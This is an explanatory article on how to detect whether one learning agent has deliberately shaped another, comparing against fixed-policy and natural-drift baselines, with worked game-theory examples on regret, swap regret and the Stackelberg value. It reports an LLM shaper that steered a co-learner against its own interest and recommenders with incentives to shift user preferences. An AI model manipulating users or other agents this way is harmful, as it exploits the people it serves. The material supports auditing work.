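# How to tell whether one agent has deliberately shaped another learner: fixed-policy and natural-drift baselines

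## What shaping another learner means and why detecting it needs a comparison

In game theory and machine learning, opponent shaping means choosing one's actions by taking into account what they will teach another party that is learning at the same time. The name comes from games, but the other party need not be an adversary, and the Cooperative AI Foundation's *The Sweeping Powers of Model-Free Opponent Shaping* suggests "co-player" as a less antagonistic word. Most learning programs treat their surroundings as a stationary environment, whose rules don't change while the program improves. According to *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026), opponent-shaping algorithms instead assume that the other players are learning agents and try to influence how they learn.

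The learner, or co-learner, is the party whose behaviour, preferences or internal parameters change through the interaction. A shaper is an agent whose behaviour steers what the learner learns. Both may be programs, but a person who scrolls through a feed every evening is also a learner.

Someone who suspects shaping usually starts with a history of the interaction, which shows how the learner changed but not how it would have changed if the agent had behaved differently. Learners change whichever agents they interact with, so the change alone is weak evidence of shaping. Detecting shaping therefore requires a second history, real or computed, for comparison.

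### A game and a feed

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. In the Cooperative AI Foundation's version, each player serves one year in prison if both cooperate and two years if both defect. If only one defects, the defector goes free and the other serves three years. Each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. When the same two players meet repeatedly, each can learn from the earlier rounds.

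In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) had two copies of a small language model play this game repeatedly, for points instead of years. When both copies were naive learners, each improving its own score while treating the other as part of a fixed environment, they ended in mutual defection, earning 1.00 point per round each. The researchers then replaced one copy with a shaper. The remaining naive learner updated its parameters after every episode of 20 rounds. The shaper updated only after five episodes, to raise its total score across all five, so that total included any effect of its early moves on the other copy's learning. After training, the shaper earned 3.96 points per round and its co-learner 0.10. The co-learner could have guaranteed itself at least 1 point per round by always defecting, so by the end it was playing against its own interest.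 The evidence comes from a single small model in games with two moves, but the difference between the two pairings is very large.

A recommender system and its user form a slower pair. *Human-AI Coevolution* (2023) describes the loop between them: users' choices determine the recommender's training data, and the trained recommender influences their next choices, which feed the next round of training. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) breaks the loop into steps. The recommender shows a slate (a list of items), the user picks an item, and the user's internal state, which includes their current preferences, then changes. The logs record the slates and choices but not the internal state. Some preferences are easier to satisfy than others, so a recommender that maximises engagement over a long period has an incentive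 to move users towards the easy ones.

### Policies, learning rules and counterfactuals

A policy is the rule an agent uses to pick its next action from what it has seen so far. In the repeated game, it takes both players' past moves and returns either the next move or a probability for each possible move. In the feed, it takes the past slates and choices and returns the next slate. The interaction history is the ordered list of what both parties did.

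The learner chooses its moves using a learning rule, just as the agent chooses its moves using a policy. *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) represents the learning rule as a function that takes the payoffs each of the learner's moves would have earned in past rounds and returns the probabilities for its next move. Because this function depends on past rounds, the agent's current actions alter how the learner responds later, so the agent may give up reward now to earn more in future rounds.

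A fixed policy stays the same over the whole interaction, but authors differ on what it may take into account. In *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games*, Collina, Fullerton and colleagues (2026) mean a fixed mixed action, with the same probabilities in every round whatever the learner does. In *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games*, Arora (2026) allows policies that depend on what has happened so far in an episode, provided the rule itself never changes. Tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move, is therefore fixed only under Arora's definition. A learner that plays against tit-for-tat may discover that defection brings defection in return. If an investigator includes tit-for-tat among the fixed policies, that influence may be part of the baseline, and a history that would show a large effect against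 constant actions alone may show none.

A counterfactual is a statement about what would have happened if conditions had been different. The counterfactual baseline is the alternative that an investigator specifies and compares with the observed history.

### Influence, learning and design

Influence is any effect of one party on another, and it can occur without anyone learning anything. A player who defects in the prisoner's dilemma immediately adds two years to the other's sentence, whichever move the other has made. A recommender that leaves an item off tonight's list keeps the user from choosing it tonight.

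Influence that works through learning changes how the learner responds when it meets the same situation again. The change may be in a program's parameters, a person's preferences, or an agent's beliefs. *Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping* (2026), for example, introduces a method that acts on the beliefs agents form about one another instead of directly on their policy parameters.

Shaping is deliberate only if the agent acts as it does because of what the learner will learn. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) separate incentive from intent in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*. A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so would increase the reward it receives in training. It has intent only if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. A system can have the incentive and never act on it because it lacks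 data or capacity, and a system trying actions at random can influence a person by accident. Researchers have not agreed on a test for intent. The size of an effect cannot establish intent, since an accidental effect may be as large as a planned one.

### The general measure

Let z be whatever aspect of the learner is under study: its probability of cooperating, say, or a person's opinion on a scale from 0 to 1. Write π for the policy the agent actually followed, π₀ for the baseline policy and T for the number of rounds. The effect of the agent on the learner is then

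effect = E[z after T rounds under π] − E[z after T rounds under π₀]

where E stands for the expected value, the average over many runs, because either party may act partly at random. The learner begins in the same state and follows the same learning rule in both terms. It must also be free to respond to π₀. Replaying its old responses against a new policy would remove the very thing under study.

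We can observe at most one side of this comparison for any given learner, because a person who has spent a year with one feed cannot spend the same year with another. The other side has to come from other people, a copy of the learner or a model of it. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues use a model. They train a network on records of what users were shown and what they chose, then use it to predict the preferences users would develop under a recommender that nobody has yet deployed. They tested the method on simulated users, whose true preferences they could look up, but it has yet to be validated on real users.

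Comparing only end states can also miss changes along the way. If an agent pushes a learner far off course and then brings it back, the effect at the end is zero. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues therefore add up, over every step, the difference between how much the user values the chosen items under the induced preferences and how much they would have valued them under the baseline preferences.

### One history, three answers

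Suppose a learner's state is a single number, such as its liking for some topic, and starts at 0.2. In each round the agent sends a signal, and the learner moves 10% of the way to it. If the agent sends 0.6 for ten rounds, the learner moves to 0.24, then to 0.276, and so on. Each round leaves 90% of the gap, so after ten rounds the learner is at 0.6 − 0.4 × 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.46.

| Baseline | Learner's end state under the baseline | Effect of the agent |
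|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| Natural drift towards 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.065 |
| Best fixed policy, if that is a constant 0.6 | 0.46 | 0 |

The figure of 0.26 rests on the assumption that the learner would not otherwise have changed, which is seldom plausible for people. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues call their own use of initial preferences as a baseline "very crude", and Carroll, Chan and colleagues point out that people change without anyone manipulating them, often for the better, as when a news reader becomes better informed.

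Natural drift is the change the learner would have undergone without the suspected shaper. If other sources would have sent it signals of 0.5, the same arithmetic puts the learner at 0.5 − 0.3 × 0.9¹⁰, just under 0.40. Three quarters of the apparent shift would therefore have happened anyway, and the agent accounts for the remaining quarter, or 0.065.

The zero in the last row rules out any extra effect from varying the signal over time, but the learner still moved by 0.26. If 0.6 is the constant signal that serves the agent best, then the agent did exactly what the best fixed policy would have done, so there is no difference between them to measure. Game theorists usually make this comparison in terms of the agent's earnings. They compare those earnings with the Stackelberg value, which is the most an agent can earn by committing to one fixed mixed action to which the other party best-responds.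 In *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019) ask when an agent can earn more than this value against a learner.

If the agent instead sends 0.4 for five rounds and 0.8 for the next five, the average signal is still 0.6, but the learner ends near 0.49 because recent signals weigh more than old ones. If the order is reversed, the learner ends near 0.43. Compared with a constant 0.6, the two schedules have effects of about +0.03 and −0.03, which come entirely from timing. An investigator who looked only at how often the agent sent each signal could not tell the schedules apart.

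A report that an agent "shifted" a learner by some amount is incomplete unless it names the baseline. Comparing the learner with its starting point shows how far it moved, while comparing it with natural drift shows how much of that movement was due to the agent. A comparison with the best fixed policy helps test whether the agent exploited the fact that the learner learns.

### What regret leaves out

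Regret is a standard counterfactual in the theory of learning in games. Mansour, Mohri and colleagues (2022), in *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games*, define a player's regret as the gap between the total it earned and the total it could have earned by playing the best single action, chosen in hindsight, in every round. A learner is called no-regret if this gap, divided by the number of rounds, shrinks towards zero as play goes on.

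The calculation requires only the record and the payoffs because it holds everyone else's moves fixed, so it ignores how they would have responded to different play. Suppose a player defects in all ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against tit-for-tat, with the prison terms given above. Tit-for-tat cooperates once and then defects nine times, so the player serves no time for the first round and 18 years for the rest. Constant cooperation against those same ten moves would have led to 28 years, so defection was the best single action and the player's regret is zero. But if the player had cooperated from the start, tit-for-tat would have cooperated too, and the player would have served ten years.

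*Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (Arora, Dekel and Tewari, 2012) proposed policy regret to fix this. Policy regret compares the player's result with what a fixed sequence of actions would have brought if the other party had responded to that sequence. In the example, it is eight years. The paper also describes an extreme case in which an adversary punishes the player in every later round for one particular opening move. After that move, all actions bring the same loss, so ordinary regret stays at zero while policy regret grows with every round.

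A learner with little regret may therefore still have been steered. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis observe that a no-regret guarantee compares the learner with a single action against the same sequence of payoffs, and has little bearing on how an agent might choose that sequence strategically. Policy regret has the right form for detecting shaping, but calculating it requires knowing how the agent would have responded if the learner had acted differently, which a record alone rarely shows.

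### What an investigator can get at

A shaper may need little access to its target. Early opponent-shaping methods had to calculate how the other player's next learning step would change, which required a model of that player. The Cooperative AI Foundation describes a later method, Model-Free Opponent Shaping, that needs only black-box access. It treats each episode of play as one move in a larger game and learns from the results which moves work best. An investigator often needs more access than the shaper had to establish what it did.

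An investigator who has only the record can compute regret and describe how the learner changed, but any claim about what a different policy would have done rests on an assumption about the learning rule. In the numerical example, anyone who knows the 10% rule can work out the end state for any series of signals. If the rule is unknown, the move from 0.2 to 0.46 could equally have come from a learner that was heading there anyway. For commercial platforms, even the record is hard to get. Carroll, Chan and colleagues note that most popular recommenders are proprietary, and that owners have little reason to let outsiders look for results that could damage them.

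An investigator who can rerun the interaction can return the learner to its starting state and put the baseline policy in the agent's place. With software this only requires copying files, so Garcia Segura and colleagues could train the same model once beside a naive learner and once beside a shaper. People can't be reset, so the nearest substitute is to assign them at random to different policies and compare the groups' averages. *Social Physics* (2026) describes recommenders, navigation systems and generative assistants as adaptive interventions at scale, "often without an untreated control group". *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) warns that even when an experimenter creates such a group, it is difficult to prevent its members from interacting with the people who receive the treatment.

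A full rerun can be unnecessary when the learner has a short memory. If the learner's response depends only on the last few rounds, an agent that holds one action for longer than that will see the same response as if it had held the action from the beginning. Arora and colleagues build an algorithm on this idea. It repeats each action for a block of rounds longer than the other party's memory, so earlier play affects the responses only in the opening rounds of each block. This method fails when memory is unlimited, because a single early move may affect every later response. For that case, they prove that no algorithm can guarantee policy regret that grows more slowly than the number of rounds.

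An investigator who can alter either party is in the strongest position. If the investigator freezes the learner by switching off its updates, any influence the agent still has on it does not work through learning. Altering the agent helps to show which of its features produces the shaping. The shaper that Garcia Segura and colleagues studied saw a running summary of past play and updated on the total over several episodes, whereas a naive learner did neither. To separate these two differences, they gave one of two naive learners a summary of all the play in the current episode and left its training unchanged. The extra information was not enough to produce shaping.

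## Comparison with the best fixed policy

The simplest fixed policy is a single mixed action. Game theorists can calculate the most an agent can earn with one, and they have proved many results about when the agent can earn more by changing its play while the other party learns.

### The Stackelberg value

Suppose the agent chooses among actions a and the learner among actions b, and write u_A(a, b) and u_L(a, b) for their payoffs. If the agent plays the mixed action α, the learner's best responses are the actions with the highest expected payoff against α. The Stackelberg value is then

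V = max u_A(α, b), over all mixed actions α and all best responses b to α

If the learner has several equally good responses, the definition uses the one that is best for the agent. V is at least what the agent would earn in a Nash equilibrium, where each player's action is a best response to the other's, because the agent could always commit to its equilibrium action.

A no-regret learner that faces the same mixed action α in every round must play best responses to it in all but a vanishing share of rounds, since every other choice adds to its regret. In the rounds where it plays best responses, the agent earns at most V on average. So if the learner has no regret and the agent's average stays above V however long the game lasts, the agent has done something other than repeat one mixed action.

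The shaper that Garcia Segura and colleagues trained on the prisoner's dilemma shows why that condition matters. V in that game is the payoff from mutual defection, and the shaper earned nearly four times as much. But the co-learner would have done far better by always defecting, so the co-learner's regret was at least 0.90 per round. Against such a learner, even an agent that never varies its play may earn more than V. An investigator should therefore compute the learner's regret before drawing any conclusion from how far the agent's payoff exceeds V.

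The excess must also last. Assos, Dagan and Daskalakis (2024), in *Maximizing utility in multi-agent environments by anticipating the behavior of other learners*, studied zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Their learner used a continuous-time version of Multiplicative Weights, a common no-regret algorithm that gives more weight to actions that would have earned more in the past. The agent's best strategy against this learner is constant, but it can still earn more than V in total because the learner needs time to find its best response. The total excess is at most log(m)/η, where m is the number of the learner's actions and η is its learning rate. With two actions and a learning rate of 0.01, the limit is about 69 points however long the game lasts, which averages 0.07 per round over 1,000 rounds and 0.0007 over 100,000.

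### When an agent can reach V and when it can beat it

Deng and colleagues prove that an agent playing against any no-regret learner can earn (V − ε)T − o(T) over T rounds, for any ε above zero. The o(T) term grows more slowly than T, so the agent's average payoff can get as close to V as it likes. The one obstacle is that the learner may have two equally good responses to the agent's chosen α and settle on the one the agent dislikes. The agent can break the tie by mixing in, with a small probability δ, some other play against which the response it wants is better than all others by at least κ. The learner then loses at least δκ in every round it does something else, so a no-regret learner does this in only o(T) rounds. The tie-breaking play exists as long as no mixture of the learner's other actions does at least as well as the wanted response against everything the agent might do.

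They also identify three situations in which the agent cannot earn more than VT + o(T), even if it watches the learner and adapts.

In a constant-sum game, the two payoffs add up to the same number in every outcome. A no-regret learner earns at least what the best fixed response to the agent's average play would have earned, minus o(T). The agent gets the rest, which is at most o(T) more than it would have earned by committing to that average play from the start.

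In any game, an agent can earn at most V against a learner with no swap regret. Unlike ordinary regret, swap regret allows a different substitute for each action the learner used. To prove the bound, Deng and colleagues group the rounds by the learner's action and average the agent's play within each group. If an action the learner played often were a poor response to its group's average, the learner would gain by replacing that action throughout the group, and it would have swap regret. Each action it played often must therefore be close to a best response, so by the definition of V the agent earned at most about V in that group.

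The bound also holds for a learner with only two actions if its ordinary regret vanishes, because its swap regret then vanishes too. Such a learner can replace the first action with the second, replace the second with the first, or exchange the two. The gain from each one-way replacement is an ordinary regret, and the gain from the exchange is the sum of those two gains.

With three actions, this protection can fail against mean-based learners. A learner is γ-mean-based if it plays an action with probability at most γ whenever that action's total payoff so far is more than γT below another action's. These totals include what an action would have earned in rounds when the learner didn't play it. A learner is mean-based if γ shrinks to zero as T grows. Multiplicative Weights and several other standard no-regret algorithms are mean-based.

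### A game in which timing pays

Deng and colleagues built a game in which an agent beats V by changing its action once. Each cell in the table below lists the agent's payoff first. The table uses 0.1 where they use a small number that shrinks as the game gets longer.

| | Left | Mid | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

To find V, let p be the probability that the agent plays Bottom. The learner expects 0.1 − 1.1p from Left, 2p − 1 from Mid and 0 from Right. Its best response is Left when p is below 1/11, which earns the agent 0; Right when p is between 1/11 and 1/2, which earns the agent 4p − 2; and Mid when p is above 1/2, which earns the agent −2. Since 4p − 2 is at most 0 in the range where the learner plays Right, no fixed mixed action earns the agent more than 0, so V = 0.

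Now let the agent play Top for 500 rounds and Bottom for 500 rounds. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the learner always plays the action with the highest running total.

| Rounds | Agent plays | Learner plays | Totals for Left, Mid, Right at the end | Agent earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–500 | Top | Left | 50, −500, 0 | 0 |
| 501–550 | Bottom | Left | 0, −450, 0 | 0 |
| 551–1,000 | Bottom | Right | −450, 0, 0 | 900 |

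The agent earns 0.9 per round, which approaches 1 as the 0.1 in the table shrinks. A real mean-based learner switches gradually, but Deng and colleagues prove that the resulting loss is only o(T).

The plan works because the learner gives every past round the same weight. In the first half, the agent builds up a 500-point deficit for Mid without losing any points itself. Once the agent switches to Bottom, Mid is the learner's best response, but erasing the deficit takes the rest of the game. For most of that time the learner plays Right, the only column in which the agent can gain points.

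The order of play is essential. If the agent plays Bottom first and Top second, Mid builds a 500-point lead that lasts to the end, and the agent earns −2 per round. A constant half-and-half mixture of the two actions earns at most 0.

The learner's ordinary regret in the profitable schedule is zero. It earned 50 points in the first half, lost them in the next 50 rounds and earned nothing afterwards, for a total of 0. No single action played throughout the game would have earned more. But the learner would have earned 450 more points if it had played Mid every time it played Right.

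Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, explains why the plan would not work on a no-swap-regret learner. Such a learner keeps a separate tally for each action, covering only the rounds in which it played that action. When it moves to Right, the tally for Right does not include the old deficit for Mid, so Mid soon looks better. The learner then switches to Mid, and the agent loses 2 points per round.

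Deng and colleagues generalise the example into a steering problem. A mean-based learner responds to its running totals, so the agent's schedule traces a path through the space of possible totals. The space divides into regions according to which of the learner's actions has the highest total. Within a region only the average of the agent's play matters, so the agent loses nothing by holding one mixed action until the path reaches a border. Deng and colleagues conjecture that the best schedule has at most as many steps as the learner has actions, or repeats a cycle of at most that length, possibly on a growing scale. If they are right, the best schedule would consist of stretches of constant play, and an investigator who examined only one stretch would see a fixed policy.

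The agent in this example never has to observe what the learner does, because it can write the schedule in advance, knowing only the game and the general type of learner. Evidence that an agent did not monitor the learner therefore does not count against the claim that it exploited the learning.

### Learners that an agent cannot manipulate

A learning algorithm is non-manipulable if, in every game and against every strategy of the agent, including strategies that adapt to the learner's moves,

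E[agent's total payoff over T rounds] ≤ V·T + o(T)

The argument about sorting rounds by the learner's action shows that no-swap-regret algorithms have this property. Mansour and colleagues prove the converse, that only no-swap-regret algorithms have it. If an algorithm has swap regret R on some sequence of payoffs, it would have gained R by playing π(b) wherever it played b. They then build a game in which the agent can reproduce that sequence through its own moves, and the agent's payoff in each round is half of what the learner would have gained from the swap. Over the whole sequence the agent earns R/2. A learner that best-responds to a fixed mixed action has nothing to gain from any swap, so V is at most zero. With the 450 points of swap regret in the example above, the agent earns 225 points more than V allows.

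A no-regret algorithm for two-player normal-form games, where each player makes one choice per round and has no private information, is non-manipulable exactly when it has no swap regret. This equivalence concerns the algorithm's performance across all games, so a learner with swap regret may still be safe in a particular one. For example, Fikioris, Sivan and Tardos (2026) note in *Learning vs. Optimizing Players in Budgeted Games* that some simple no-regret bidding algorithms withstand a seller who tries to steer them in auctions.

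Low regret on every interval of rounds is a stricter condition than low regret over the whole game, but it does not give the same protection. Fikioris and colleagues describe a learner that meets this condition and gradually shifts its probabilities towards whichever action has just done better. In a game with three actions on each side, an agent that switches its action whenever this learner becomes certain of one move earns about 1/2 per round, although V is 1/3.

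In practice V is a soft ceiling, because a finite game always leaves a learner with some regret. Hartline bounds the agent's average payoff by

V + C·r

where r is the learner's swap regret per round and C is a constant that depends on the game. He gives an example in which C is very large. The agent earns 1 if it plays Up while the learner plays Left, and 0 otherwise. The learner earns a tiny amount ε if it plays Right against Up, and 0 otherwise. Any chance of Up makes Right the best response, so V is 0. But the learner loses only ε by staying with Left, so C is 1/ε. If ε is 0.01, a learner with swap regret of just 0.001 per round can still leave the agent 0.1 per round.

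Standard bounds on per-round swap regret shrink with the square root of the number of rounds, so a tenfold reduction takes a hundred times as many rounds. In Hartline's game, an agent that always plays Up could earn more than V for a long time just because its co-learner has little to gain by adapting. An investigator therefore has to compare the excess over V with C·r before attributing it to timing.

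### Private information and budgets

In a Bayesian game, the learner has private information, such as how much an item for sale is worth to it, and the agent knows only the probability of each possibility. Hartline recounts a 2018 result by Braverman and colleagues about a seller who repeatedly offers an item to a mean-based buyer. By changing the terms over time, the seller can extract nearly all of the buyer's surplus, which is more than V, the revenue from the best fixed selling policy.

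Running a separate no-swap-regret algorithm for each value the item could have does not always protect a buyer. Mansour and colleagues found simple games in which the agent still gains a fixed amount per round above V. They also give one condition that guarantees protection and a weaker one that every protected learner must satisfy. Their results don't settle whether learners that meet only the weaker condition are protected.

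*Swap Regret and Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2025) closed the gap with a measure called profile swap regret. The average joint play of the two parties can be broken into pairs of strategies in different ways, and each way gives a total for what the learner would gain by best-responding within each pair. Profile swap regret is the smallest of these totals. A learner is non-manipulable in Bayesian games and in games where players move several times in sequence if and only if it keeps this quantity low. Efficient algorithms can keep it low, but computing it from a finished record is NP-hard, so no efficient method works in all cases unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. Building a protected learner is therefore easier than checking one from its record.

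The baseline has to change when the agent has a budget. An advertiser with a fixed sum for a month of auctions, for example, has less left for tomorrow if it spends today. Fikioris and colleagues show that a budgeted agent may do better by spending heavily for one part of the game and sparingly for the rest than by keeping to one mixed action, even if the learner responds optimally in each part. They therefore replace V with a budgeted Stackelberg value, which lets the agent commit to as many as two phases. One phase is enough if only the learner has a budget. An agent that changes its behaviour once may only be managing its money, and anyone who compared it with one mixed action would wrongly attribute the gain to the learner's learning.

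Budgets also limit the learner, which cannot guarantee low regret against every sequence of moves because it cannot know whether to spend now or save for better opportunities. Fikioris and colleagues nevertheless construct an efficient algorithm that limits any agent to the budgeted value plus a total that grows only with the square root of T. The algorithm also has low regret during every stretch in which the agent keeps to one mixed action, as long as there are few such stretches. They needed separate techniques for the two guarantees. Without budgets, low swap regret gives both guarantees, but a budgeted learner can resist manipulation and still do badly against an agent that never changes its play.

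### Computing the best plan

In an ordinary two-player game, V is easy to calculate. For each of the learner's actions, a linear program finds the agent's best mixed action among those that make the learner's action a best response. V is the agent's highest payoff across these solutions. In Bayesian games, Mansour and colleagues prove that V is hard even to approximate closely.

The best changing strategy is much harder to find. Assos and colleagues proved that when the learner always plays the best response to the whole history, no efficient method can get arbitrarily close to the agent's optimum unless P = NP. Their proof left open whether an efficient method could bring the agent's average shortfall per round toward zero as the number of rounds grows. In 2025 Assos, Dagan and Rajaraman ruled this out for Multiplicative Weights, and in 2026 Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis extended the result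 to a broad range of mean-based learners. For some constant c above zero, no efficient method can guarantee the agent a total over T rounds within cT of the best sequence of actions, even if the method may use mixed actions and the benchmark is limited to pure ones.

Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis base their proof on a known hard problem, finding a large set of points in a network with no two of them linked. In their game, the agent must spend rounds activating a point before it can collect a reward from it. The learner has additional actions that limit the reward when the agent activates linked points. A nearly optimal plan would therefore identify a large unlinked set.

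These results concern the hardest games. The schedule of Top followed by Bottom needed no search, so a shaper can profit without coming near the optimum. Because of the hardness, an investigator can usually find V but not the most a shaper could have earned. A small excess over V may therefore come from a clumsy shaper or from a game with little to gain.

Zero-sum games are an exception. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis show that in these games, if an agent best-responds to the learner's current probabilities in each round, its total payoff falls short of the best possible total by at most the learner's regret bound.

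### Tit-for-tat and the agent's memory

Tit-for-tat is a fixed rule, but it can teach a learner to cooperate. In the prison-term version of the prisoner's dilemma, V is the outcome of mutual defection, two years per round. If a tit-for-tat player meets a learner that discovers how its own moves affect the next round, the learner starts to cooperate. Both then serve one year per round, so the tit-for-tat player serves a year less per round than V.

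This does not contradict the theorem about learners with two actions. Given the other player's moves, defection always saves one year, so every round of cooperation adds a year to the learner's regret. A no-regret learner can therefore cooperate in only a vanishing share of rounds, and against tit-for-tat it ends up in mutual defection. Tit-for-tat can teach cooperation only to a learner that takes account of how the other player will respond, and such a learner may have high ordinary regret because it understands that its moves affect the other player's.

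If the baseline includes tit-for-tat, as Arora's definition of a fixed policy does, it matters how much of the history a rule may use. For example, "play Top for 500 rounds, then Bottom" is also a fixed rule if rules may depend on the number of rounds played. *Pareto-Optimal Algorithms for Learning in Games* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider, 2024) defines a learning algorithm as a mapping from the history of play to the next action, and the same description fits any plan for shaping a learner. If the baseline may use the entire history, the best fixed policy and the best changing strategy are the same, so no agent can exceed the baseline.

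The comparison therefore needs a limit on memory. Write V_m for the most an agent can earn per round in the long run against a given learner with a rule that depends only on the last m rounds. Each increase in m admits more rules, so

V₀ ≤ V₁ ≤ V₂ ≤ …

For a no-regret learner, V₀ equals V. In the tit-for-tat example, the agent earns one year more than V₀ but no more than V₁, since tit-for-tat depends only on the previous round. Ordinary reciprocity may therefore explain an excess over V₀, but exceeding V₁ requires a rule that uses a longer history or a clock.

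A larger m makes the test less sensitive. The agent that Fikioris and colleagues describe, which switches whenever the learner becomes certain of one move, needs little more than the learner's latest probabilities and its own last action, because those probabilities already reflect all earlier play. A baseline that allows one round of memory and lets the agent see the learner's probabilities could include this strategy, and the agent would then show no excess over V. An investigator who reports the excess over both V₀ and V₁ at least shows how much the result depends on the choice of m.

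### Shaping without a gain, and gains without harm

An agent may shape a learner and still earn less than V. In the game with Top and Bottom, the agent that chose the wrong order moved the learner firmly to Mid and lost 2 points per round. An agent that doesn't know the learner's payoffs can easily make this mistake, because it can't tell which responses its actions will encourage.

Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider (2025), in *Learning to Play Against Unknown Opponents*, cite a proof that a player unsure of its opponent's payoffs may be unable, in any equilibrium of the repeated game, to earn the average of what it would get from the best commitment against each possible opponent. The opponents in that setting plan ahead, unlike the no-regret learners in the theorems above. Because uncertainty can lower the payoff of even a player that plans well, a payoff below V is weak evidence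 that no shaping took place.

V also depends on the agent's payoffs, which an investigator may not know. A recommender's operator might value viewing time, subscriptions or advertising sales, and each would give a different V. If the investigator assumes the wrong payoffs, an agent that exploits its users' learning may appear to do worse than a fixed policy would.

A gain above V also does not establish that the learner lost anything. In the game with Top and Bottom, the agent can secure V by always playing Top, which gives the learner 0.1 per round. The half-and-half mixture also yields V if the learner responds with Right, but it gives the learner 0. The learner also earned 0 under the profitable schedule, so it was worse off than under constant Top but no worse off than under the mixture. The agent's gain was 0.9 in both comparisons. To assess harm, an investigator has to compare the learner's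 own payoffs and say which fixed policy the agent would otherwise have followed.

Arunachaleswaran and colleagues (2024) cite work on contracts in which a learner and the agent dealing with it both do better when the learner uses a manipulable no-regret algorithm. They also compare algorithms from the learner's point of view, calling one dominated if another does at least as well against every possible agent and clearly better against at least one. Multiplicative Weights is dominated in some games. The researchers prove that no-swap-regret algorithms are never dominated, but infinitely many other algorithms are also undominated, including some that give the agent more room to steer the learner. A learner with some idea of what the agent wants may benefit from choosing one of these.

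## What a record of play alone can show

An auditor often has only a transcript of the moves both parties made and can't rerun the interaction under another policy. An auditor who also knows the payoffs can still draw one inference from V, the cap on what an agent can earn against a learner without swap regret. If the agent kept earning clearly more than V, the learner must have had swap regret.

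### The footprint

Hartline's bound on the agent's average payoff, V + C·r, puts a number on this. If the agent earned V + g per round, then r, the learner's swap regret per round, is at least g/C, and over T rounds

learner's total swap regret ≥ (g/C)·T

So if the margin g stays constant as the game goes on, the learner's swap regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

An auditor can also use the proof by Deng and colleagues, which groups the rounds by the learner's action, to find where any payoff above V came from. It must have come from groups in which the learner's action was a poor response to the agent's average play in those rounds.

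Recall the game in which the agent beat V = 0 by playing Top for 500 rounds and then Bottom for 500. Sorted by the learner's action, the record looks like this:

| Learner's action | Agent's play in those rounds | Best response to that play | Learner's gain from swapping | Agent's earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 500 Top, 50 Bottom | Left or Right | 0 | 0 |
| Right | 450 Bottom | Mid | 450 | 900 |

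All of the agent's profit came from the rounds in which the learner played Right. Against a mixture that plays Bottom with probability p above 1/2, a learner that plays Right gives the agent 4p − 2 and gives up 2p − 1 by not playing Mid. The agent's gain is twice the learner's loss, so C is 2 in this game, and a profit of 900 implies at least 450 points of swap regret, the amount in the table. In Deng and colleagues' version, where the learner's small reward for Left shrinks as the game gets longer, the gain from replacing Right with Mid approaches T/2.

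The learner's ordinary regret is zero, so this record would pass the usual regret check but fail the swap regret check.

As Collina and colleagues point out, regret in a game of this kind depends only on how often each combination of actions occurred. Here three counts are enough to calculate it: 500 rounds of Top with Left, 50 of Bottom with Left and 450 of Bottom with Right. The agent's profit depended on timing, but shuffling the thousand rounds would leave the swap regret at 450. Swap regret therefore can't distinguish an agent that led the learner into bad responses from one that happened to meet a learner that made them.

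### Swap regret without a shaper

Suppose the learner plays Right out of habit and the agent plays Bottom in every round. The agent earns 2 per round, far above V, and the learner has a swap regret of 1 per round, even though nobody has taught it anything. Checking ordinary regret helps here because it is also 1 per round, since always playing Mid would have earned the learner that much more. High swap regret with low ordinary regret is therefore more suspicious than high swap regret alone.

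Even that combination can arise without a shaper. The learner's regret depends on its own payoffs and on what it faced, regardless of the cause. If Top and Bottom were two kinds of weather and the weather changed halfway through, a learner that follows its running totals would end up with the same zero regret and 450 points of swap regret.

Cooperation also leaves this footprint. Two prisoners who cooperate in every round both do better than V, yet each has a swap regret of one year per round, because defecting would have shortened their own sentence by a year each time. Ordinary reciprocity, which benefits both prisoners here, could have produced this record.

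In a two-player game with one choice per round, low swap regret rules out a large and lasting excess over V, provided C isn't huge. The agent may still have steered the learner without profiting. With several learners, the agent may gain by varying its play even if each learner has no swap regret.

In Bayesian games and games with several moves in sequence, an auditor would need the profile swap regret of Arunachaleswaran and colleagues. This is hard to compute from a transcript because mixed play can be split into pure strategies in more than one way. Suppose a learner makes two yes-or-no choices at once and says yes to each half the time. It may be mixing "yes to both" with "no to both", or "yes, no" with "no, yes", and a swap rule could treat these mixtures very differently. Profile swap regret is the smallest total over all such splits, so a single split with a low total is enough to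 show that the regret is low. To show that it is high, an auditor has to rule out a low total for every possible split.

### Audits of pricing algorithms

Regulators face this problem when sellers let algorithms set prices, because the algorithms can arrive at high prices without any agreement between the sellers. Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, propose auditing each seller's records for swap regret, which they call calibrated regret. For each price the seller posted, the auditor estimates how much more the seller would have earned by posting some other price on the same occasions. If no replacement price would have earned much more, the seller was responding well to its market, and under their proposal its pricing counts as non-collusive whatever its rivals did.

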